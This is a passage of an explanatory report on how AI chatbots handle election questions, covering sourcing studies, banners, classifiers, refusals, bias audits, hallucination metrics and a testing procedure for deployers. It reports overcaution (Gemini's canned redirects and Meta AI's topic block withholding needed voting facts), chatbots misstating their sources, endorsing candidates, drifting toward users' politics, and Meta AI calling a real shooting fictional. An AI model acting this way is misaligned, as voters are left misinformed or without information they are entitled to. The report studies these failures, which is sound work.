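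Even after a search, a model can give an incomplete list of candidates. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by an American nonprofit, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, in early 2026. It found no factual errors in 402 responses, most of them about voting procedures, dates and candidates. But ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. The worst results were for Arizona, which had at least nine candidates and was still accepting more. These answers linked to Wikipedia more than five times on average and hardly ever to a state election site. Such a list can contain no errors and still leave voters unaware of some of their choices, and it isn't neutral if the missing candidates tend to be the less famous ones.

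A study by Forum AI found much worse results. It put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). States United mainly asked questions whose answers are on an official website, which probably explains some of the difference.

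### Which pages it finds

A model with no political lean can still write a slanted answer if the search returns mostly one side's pages. In an audit published by Politico magazine in September 2026, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, gave seven chatbots election prompts involving 12 partisan websites that look like local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site.

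The rate ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT (17 of 24 answers) to 29.2% for Grok (7 of 24). With so few answers per chatbot, the order of the chatbots in between means little. The prompts also centered on chosen sites, so the results can't show how often chatbots cite such sites in response to ordinary election questions. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, because it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

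Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more during the period. The imbalance may therefore come from how much each side published rather than from any preference in the models. If so, making the models more even-handed wouldn't remove it.

Campaigns have noticed that they can affect the sources chatbots draw on. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that found that chatbots mostly cite news coverage, but that the strongest references were explainers, including party platforms and campaign websites. The study advised campaigns to state their candidates' positions more clearly online to influence the answers.

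A developer can respond by favoring trusted sources. This is easy for the registration deadline, because the office that sets the deadline also publishes it. State and local governments already supplied 41.5% of the 3,481 links that States United collected. No office has the same authority on how a higher minimum wage would affect jobs, so a developer that chose which economists and newspapers to trust would be making a political choice. Official sources can also be slanted. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked Gemini how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and a Russian embassy. None of them mentioned that Putin's long rule depended on changes to the constitution.

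Giving a model selected evidence can improve its accuracy. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models checking claims from memory scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Extra reasoning added 0.06 on average. Web search helped more, but inconsistently.

### Whether the answer matches its sources

The RTBF example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to news questions, which they had collected from free versions of four chatbots in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems, at 20%.

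| Chatbot | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

All four chatbots had significant accuracy problems at about the same rate, between 18% and 22%. But Gemini's answers were much harder for readers to check, because 42% of them had no link to a specific page.

The Finnish broadcaster Yle described many references as "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support its claims. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, but then stated that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article to report that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

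The broadcasters had told the chatbots to use their own news sites where possible. EBU suggests that this may have led Gemini to credit broadcasters it hadn't linked to, so its sourcing score might have been better without that instruction. The chatbots have also changed since the test. The share of the BBC's answers with a significant problem had already fallen from 51% in its first test, in December 2024, to 37% in this one.

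Research from Washington University in St. Louis, cited in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), found that the cited pages still didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Only a small fraction of those claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked a citation. Google replied that an overview sometimes combines several pages.

### More answers, more errors

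Search also makes chatbots answer more often. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) tested ten chatbots on false claims in the news and attributes the change below to real-time web search. The last row is the remainder.

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Answered without repeating it | 51% | 65% |

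False answers nearly doubled, but good answers also increased. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% (18 ÷ 69) to 35%. If that share had stayed at 26%, answering every question would have raised false answers from 18% to 26% of the total, about half of the actual increase. The other half could be because the chatbots relied on worse sources or because the questions they used to decline were harder.

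NPR ran a similar test with NewsGuard in July 2026, using 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries on search pages left them unchallenged more often than those results did. Claude cited state-aligned sites more in its failed answers than in its successful ones, which suggests that poor sources were part of the problem.

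Some answers put the correction where few people would read it. Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR didn't count this as a debunking.

### Banners and official data

Fixed controls don't depend on the model's judgment, at least once something has set them off. Here they are in order of bluntness:

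| Control | What the user gets | What the user can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banner | The model's answer and a link | The banner | The answer can still be wrong |
| Classifier | Whatever the software does with a flagged request | Often nothing | It flags harmless requests and misses others |
| Canned redirect | A fixed sentence and a link | The redirect, but not the reason | It blocks easy questions along with hard ones |
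| Topic refusal | A fixed sentence | The refusal, but not its limits | It withholds facts that people need |

Claude displays a banner when someone asks about registration, polling places, election dates or ballots. For the 2026 midterms, the banner linked to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service with current voting information. States United recommends that other companies do the same, because the link appears whether or not the model answers correctly. Without a banner, the models did not reliably refer voters to official sites. ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 88.2% of its answers about the nearest polling place but in only 33.6% of its other answers.

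xAI's Grok got a similar notice in August 2024. After President Biden left the presidential race, Grok gave out false ballot deadlines, and five state election chiefs complained to Elon Musk. As Fortune (2024) reported, the chatbot then began its answers to election questions with a pointer to Vote.gov, a government website. According to Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Secretaries of State Welcome Changes to X’s AI Search Assistant* (2024), election-related terms in the question set off the notice. A trigger like this is easy to predict, but it could miss a voter who asks, "What's the last day to sign up for November?"

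In the same year, ChatGPT sent people who asked how to vote to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials. OpenAI (2024) counted about 1 million such responses in the month before the election. On Election Day and the day after, about 2 million responses told people to check news organizations such as the Associated Press and Reuters for results. These figures don't measure how many people followed the advice.

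For the midterms, OpenAI and Google went further and brought official data into their products. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a feed from Democracy Works, the nonprofit behind TurboVote, which compiles registration rules and voting locations with state and local officials. ChatGPT also shows live vote counts from the Associated Press. Richardson's *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026) describes much the same in Google Search and the Gemini app. A feed like this is a form of retrieval in which the source is chosen in advance. It can answer the question about the registration deadline directly instead of sending the user to another site, as a banner does.

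Banners and voting data don't help much when a user asks whom to vote for. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude told one voter in the Los Angeles mayoral primary to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. A TurboVote link under that answer wouldn't have made it more neutral. The day before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong.

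### Classifiers

Besides searching for keywords, software can use a classifier, a program (often a small model) that estimates how likely a message is to belong to some category, such as questions about voting. The product acts on any message that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more messages that belong to the category, but also more that don't.

Even an accurate classifier can flag many messages by mistake, because most messages have nothing to do with elections. Suppose 10,000 out of a million messages are about voting. A classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest would flag 9,500 messages correctly and 9,900 by mistake. A banner would show those 9,900 people a link they don't need, but a refusal would leave them without an answer to a question unrelated to voting. A developer can therefore set a much lower threshold for showing a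 banner than for refusing.

After someone tried to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, people shared a photo of him with his fist raised and a doctored version in which the Secret Service agents seemed to be smiling. Meta correctly put a fact-check label on the doctored version, but its software for finding near-copies then mistakenly put the same label on the real photo, according to *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* (Kaplan, 2024).

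Anthropic uses classifiers to detect possible violations of its election rules, such as attempts to spread misleading voting information, and has a team that investigates coordinated abuse. Users may never know that a classifier has read their messages. Anthropic also tests its models with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Without the legitimate requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Opus 4.7 handled all 600 appropriately and Sonnet 4.6 handled 99.8%, but these results don't show how often the classifiers are wrong.

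### Canned redirects

Before the 2024 elections, Google chose a blunter control for Gemini. It had reason to be cautious. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes an early test in which expert raters judged about half of chatbots' answers to election questions inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2, for example, generated the false claim that Californians could vote by text message.

In place of an answer, Gemini returned a message that it was still learning how to answer the question and that the user should try Google Search. Tech Monitor got this message both when it asked whether Biden should win a second term and when it asked how to register to vote in the UK. Google later applied election restrictions to AI Overviews, YouTube's summaries of live chats, custom versions of Gemini and image generation. The company explained that the technology could make mistakes about candidates,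 voting procedures and results.

The redirect was predictable and couldn't give a wrong deadline. If it covered every candidate, it also treated them all alike. But the voter with three questions about the minimum-wage measure would have received the same sentence three times, even if one asked for a simple fact like the registration deadline. An even-handed refusal can still leave people without information they need to vote, and OpenAI counts unjustified refusals as a form of political bias.

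A change in February 2026 had some of the same effects. Partway through the States United study, Google began to replace its written summaries on election questions with a bare list of links:

| Google's AI Overviews | Written summaries | Links only |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 224.5 words | 9 words |
| Average number of links | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| Responses recommending a state election site | 55.6% | 0% |

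The list couldn't contain a false sentence, but voters had to work out which of its nine or ten links was the official one. Summaries came back on some days and then disappeared. Spot checks suggested that searches on other subjects still produced summaries. When the researchers asked Google's AI about the change, it mentioned fewer hallucinations and more revenue, but a chatbot's account of its own product is weak evidence. By September, Google was promising official voting data in AI Overviews. Richardson doesn't say whether the company has lifted its 2024 restrictions.

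### Refusing a topic

After the attempt on Trump's life, Meta stopped its chatbot, Meta AI, from discussing the shooting. The chatbot's training data ended before the shooting, and early reports were full of confusion and conspiracy theories. According to Kaplan, the company decided that a generic reply with no information was better than a wrong answer.

Despite the block, Meta AI still answered in a small number of cases, and sometimes claimed that the shooting hadn't happened. When one user asked why it had plenty of information about Kamala Harris's campaign but not about the assassination attempt, Meta AI replied that the attempt was "a fictional event" and the Harris campaign a real one, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rails against Big Tech censoring information about assassination attempt*.

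Kaplan describes these errors as hallucinations that continued despite the block, not because of it. But the block did nothing to prevent them, because it gave the model no new information. If an event is missing from a model's training data, the model may deny that it happened when a question gets past the filter. The filter may have missed this user's question because it was about a difference in coverage. Search results or a short notice in the system prompt would have given the model the basic facts.

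The refusals also looked political, because the chatbot would discuss one candidate's campaign but not the shooting of the other. Kaplan denied any bias, acknowledged that people could get that impression, and said Meta should have updated the responses sooner. A block like this makes most sense in the first hours after an event, when even careful reporters don't know what happened. Once the main facts are clear, the block withholds accurate information, so it needs an end date or someone responsible for removing it.

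A company can also block individual questions after a failure. When NPR showed Microsoft the queries on which Bing's AI summaries had repeated propaganda, those queries stopped producing summaries. Blocking them removes the known errors but may do little to prevent errors about the next false story. It also means that a later test with the same questions will make the product look better than it is.

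### Filters that serve a government

The same tools can enforce a target that isn't neutral. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the state. A 2024 technical standard for applying these rules requires developers to keep a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords and two sets of at least 500 test questions each. The chatbot should refuse at least 95% of the questions in the forbidden set and no more than 5% of those in the permitted set.

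Technically, the Chinese standard's test resembles Anthropic's test with harmful and legitimate requests, since it counts both missed blocks and false ones. The tests differ in who decides what belongs in each set. A filter that met the Chinese standard perfectly would be predictable and precise, but would still hide one side of many political questions.

Government control of the media can also affect chatbots that have no such filter. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked language models about China's government and leaders. The answers were more positive in Chinese than in English, and the researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. They attribute this to the government's control of the media, which produce much of the text that models learn from. A developer in a free country could reproduce the slant without intending to.

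Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) reports that the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found leading chatbots far more willing to criticize democratic leaders than authoritarian ones. This difference could come from training data, post-training or a filter.

When a company has released its model's weights, outsiders can sometimes narrow down the cause of a refusal by asking the downloaded model and the company's own app the same questions. If only the app refuses, the likely cause is a filter or the system prompt. If both refuse, the company probably trained the refusal into the model, and removing the software around it won't produce an answer.

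## Checking the finished product

Each technique described so far changes one part of a chatbot, but users see only the combined result. Even if training has made a model even-handed, its answers can be one-sided when the prompt requires them to be short or the search returns mostly one party's pages. In 2026, journalists and academics ran several large independent tests of chatbots. Two of these tests produced nearly opposite results for OpenAI's models, probably in large part because the testers asked for different kinds of answers.

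### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported the Washington Post's test in June. The Post used policy questions from the study of perceived slant by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. A reporter read each 30-word answer and marked whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* give the scores:

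| Model | Only left | Only right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

GPT-5.5 endorsed abolishing the Electoral College, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting single-payer health care. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya on conservative principles, but half of Arya's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. A company's political intentions are therefore a poor guide to its model's answers.

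Grok gave only one side in 73% of its answers, compared with 7% for Gemini. Averaging the answers so that left-only and right-only ones cancel out would make the two models look equally neutral, because left-only answers lead by 7 percentage points for both. Someone who asked Grok a single question would probably get a one-sided answer, and couldn't predict from the average which side it would take.

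Giving both sides isn't always a strength. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory for resources. That answer counts as balanced under the Post's scoring, though many readers would call it false balance.

Chance probably doesn't explain the results. The Post asked each question five times and had a small OpenAI model label the answers. The labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the shares stayed fairly stable. But OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google couldn't reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more room to give context. The LessWrong repeat supports that objection, because GPT-5.5 and Claude both gave fewer one-sided answers without the word limit.

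### Sweden's 107 issues

Before Sweden's September election, a Swedish team tested longer texts in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026). The team took 97 policy proposals from three online guides that match voters with parties, and added ten of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech, an opinion piece or a social media caption. Each task had three versions, which asked for a text about the proposal, on why it was a good idea, or on why it was a bad idea. This made 24,717 Swedish prompts for each of six models, or 148,302 in all.

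Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the texts from +2 (only supports the proposal) to −2 (only opposes it). When the prompts didn't specify a side on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts wholly in favor, 1 mostly in favor, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against. It also refused three times. Leaving out the refusals, its position was:

(11 × 2 + 1 − 17 − 20 × 2) ÷ 74 = −0.46

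The other five models averaged +0.83. The researchers then compared each model's position with those of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. Grok was 1.54 points from the Social Democrats, who completely opposed a third legal gender (−2), and 2.46 points from the Left Party, which completely supported it.

The table shows how many of the 107 issues drew mostly balanced texts and how many drew mostly one-sided supportive ones, along with each model's average distance from three parties. The Left Party is the furthest left of the eight parties, and the Sweden Democrats are on the nationalist right.

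| Model | Mostly balanced | Mostly one-sided support | Left Party | Social Democrats | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.74 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

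Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that all six models were nearest to the center-left Social Democrats. Grok, the exception in the title, was almost exactly as close to the center-right Moderates. No model was significantly closer to one party than to another after the researchers corrected for making many comparisons.

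Grok differed most from the other models on migration, crime and gender. It scored +1.22 on requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other models averaged −0.03. It was also much more favorable to prison sentences for children, scoring +1.40 against an average of +0.63.

The distances are weaker evidence of moderation than they appear. The parties' positions are always −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that wrote a perfectly balanced text every time would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. It would look closest to the party with the mildest positions. That may explain much of the result for GPT Chat Latest, which mostly wrote balanced texts.

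A model could also end up near the middle by supporting whatever the prompt proposed. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, almost as high as their score for a third legal gender, although the two proposals are politically opposed. Some supposedly neutral prompts invited support, such as a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. No model opposed a proposal in most of its texts. Bruinsma and colleagues warn against reading this support as a left-wing or right-wing ideology. They also hadn't finished checking the grader's labels against human ones.

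GPT Chat Latest's balanced texts differ sharply from GPT-5.5's one-sided answers in the Post's test. The models, languages and questions also differed, so nobody can attribute the whole contrast to one cause. But the Swedish texts could run to 1,024 tokens (several hundred words), which left far more room for both sides than the Post's 30 words.

### Princeton's test in users' own accounts

Neither test used a real person's ChatGPT account, where the memory feature may draw on earlier conversations even if the user hasn't asked ChatGPT to remember anything. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes how Princeton researchers measured the effect on 160 Americans in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine from October 31 to November 3.

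The participants first told the researchers about their politics, and the researchers didn't share this information with ChatGPT. A browser extension then used each participant's account to ask ChatGPT about Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and how to vote. In one question, it gave the cost of living as the user's main concern and asked which candidate to support in the Texas Senate race. The extension sent every question twice with memory on and twice with memory off.

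A Claude model and a GPT model scored the answers from −3 (favors the Democratic side) to +3 (favors the Republican side). Neither was told which answers had used memory. The researchers asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off, so they could subtract the ordinary variation between answers from the same setting. For example, if the answers score −1 and 0 with memory off and +1 and +2 with memory on, answers from different settings differ by 2 points on average, and answers from the same setting differ by 1. Subtracting gives a memory effect of 1 point.

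The measured effect was much smaller, at 0.12 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely the scores vary), or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. Both results were statistically significant, though the researchers call their analysis preliminary.

A small average shift can include large changes for a few people. An average of 0.1 points could mean that most answers moved slightly, or that one in 30 moved by 3 points. In one of the project's examples, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate, and the judges rated the answer −3. The answer an Ohio Republican got about prescription drug costs moved from −1.5 to 0.

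Such open advice was rare. The judges found an endorsement in only 2 of 576 answers to voting questions, both with memory on. The slant seems to come mostly from what the answers emphasize, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. The structure did change a little: answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to a passage quoted by Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*

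The study may miss some personalization, because a model can often see a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off. It also tested single questions, and a long political conversation may affect the answers more.

*AI Pandering* audited ChatGPT and Grok by having language models play users who revealed their politics indirectly. Over several turns on immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, the chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They also adjusted their confidence in factual claims, so personalization can affect accuracy as well as balance.

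If a product has equal numbers of Democratic and Republican users, shifts in its answers toward each user's side cancel out in the average. A test from a blank account wouldn't detect them either.

### Why developers' scores differ

Anthropic reports even-handedness of about 95% for its recent models, yet 43% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers in the Post's test gave only the left's arguments. Both figures can be right, because the tests differ in several ways:

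| Test | What it ran on | What it compared | User history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | API, with the Post's own prompt | The arguments within each answer | None |
| Sweden | API | Each text's stance and the parties' positions | None |
| Princeton | Users' ChatGPT accounts | The same question with and without memory | Real |
| Anthropic's paired prompts | Claude, with or without a system prompt | Answers to two opposing requests | None |

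Paired prompts show whether a model helps both sides when asked, but not which side it takes when nobody specifies one. In the Swedish test, Claude followed 91% of requests to argue for a proposal and 99% of requests to argue against one. A model could follow both kinds of request equally often and still favor the left in a 30-word answer to an open question.

Testing through an API also leaves out parts of the product. The Post, for example, used its own instructions instead of the chatbots' usual ones. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports the same problem outside politics.

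Where the political center lies depends on the country. Bruinsma and colleagues note that an American study with a similar design placed every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that models look more centrist in Sweden because its politics are generally further left on taxes and welfare. But in Denmark, where the political setting is similar, researchers asked models to take positions on statements from candidate-matching quizzes and concluded that chatbots are biased and unsuitable for political advice, according to University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). Some of the difference between the Swedish and Danish results may come from requiring models to take a position instead of asking them for a text.

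Web search adds another source of variation. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models looked up about the 2026 Senate races and found that Grok favored the New York Times while Claude relied on Wikipedia. OpenAI's bias evaluation excludes web search, so it can't detect any slant from a model's choice of sources or from the partisan local news sites that NewsGuard found chatbots citing.

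### How often models guess

Outside tests of accuracy can also mislead readers who don't know what a percentage measures. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience. Models answer its 3,000 private questions in their own words and without tools, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A model therefore can't search the web and has to recall the answer, guess or abstain.

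The firm's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't give the correct answer:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (all questions − correct answers)

Artificial Analysis reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The last figure means that GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

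A knowledgeable model can score badly because its correct answers don't count in the denominator. Here are two invented models on 3,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,700 | 1,200 |
| Wrong | 180 | 360 |
| Abstained | 120 | 1,440 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 20% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 6% | 12% |
| Share of attempted answers that were correct | 94% | 77% |

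Model A has three times model B's hallucination rate but gives half as many wrong answers. Model B is better at abstaining when it lacks an answer, but a definite answer from model A is more likely to be right. A model that abstained on every question would have a perfect hallucination rate of 0%.

Claude Opus 5.5 shows the same pattern. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October that it led AA-Omniscience overall with a score of 48, despite its 50% hallucination rate. If that score is still the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, as it was when the firm introduced the test, Claude got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong.

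Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions. If it abstains on the rest, it earns 11 of the 15 points (6 for accuracy and 5 for never guessing wrongly). If it guesses on the rest and is right a tenth of the time, its accuracy rises to 64%, but its hallucination rate is 100%, so it earns only 6.4 points. Unlike most of the benchmarks Kalai and colleagues reviewed, the index gives developers a reason to discourage guessing. Lower hallucination helped Gemini 4 Argon match GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

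These rates describe models without search, so they don't predict how often a finished chatbot will be wrong. A chatbot might look up a fact missing from its model, or find an old page and repeat it in confident language. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated.

### A procedure for deployers

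Suppose a city library builds a chatbot for local voters on a commercial model. The developer's published scores don't cover the library's prompt, search settings or filters, so the library needs its own test:

1. **Write a mixed set of questions.** It should include facts with known answers, such as the registration deadline, facts that nobody has published, open questions about the minimum wage, and matched requests to argue for and against an increase. The library should keep some questions private, so that nobody can fix those answers individually.
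2. **Test the full product.** Testers should use the same interface as voters, with the prompt, search and filters switched on. They should save each answer with its sources, date and model version.
3. **Repeat each question.** Two runs under identical conditions show how much answers vary by chance. Rare failures need many runs: if testers see no endorsements in 100 independent answers, the true rate could still be about 3%.
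4. **Vary the user's history.** Testers can compare a blank account with accounts whose earlier chats suggest left-wing or right-wing views. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a simple version, in which researchers gave ChatGPT three personas' opinions through its memory and custom instructions, then asked eight questions.
5. **Vary the language.** The library should test every language its voters use and have fluent speakers check the questions, since a translation can change how partisan a phrase sounds.
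6. **Check the grader.** People with different politics should score a sample of the answers without seeing the grader model's labels.
7. **Report each outcome separately.** The results should list correct answers, errors, refusals, left-leaning answers and right-leaning answers.

A combined score can hide what went wrong. For example, Forum AI found that 90% of chatbots' election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", as Bloomberg Government reported, but only about 36% contained a factual error.

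Refusals can make a product look more neutral than it is. Suppose an update cuts slanted answers from 20% to 12% of all responses but raises refusals from zero to 40%. Of the answers the chatbot still gives, 20% are slanted (12 ÷ 60), the same as before. Blank responses should also be counted separately. Bruinsma and colleagues received 1,952 of them, mostly from DeepSeek, and discovered them only in a later audit because the software had recorded the requests as completed.

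The library should rerun the test after any change to the model, prompt, search or filters. It should also run a smaller version on a schedule, because companies often update models without announcing it (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). During an election, even an unchanged product can give different answers as new pages appear online. *Q&A* (Abazorius, 2026) describes a public dashboard, built by MIT researchers, that tracked chatbots' answers about the midterms in real time. A library could do the same on a small scale by asking the product for the registration deadline every morning and comparing the answer with the election office's website.
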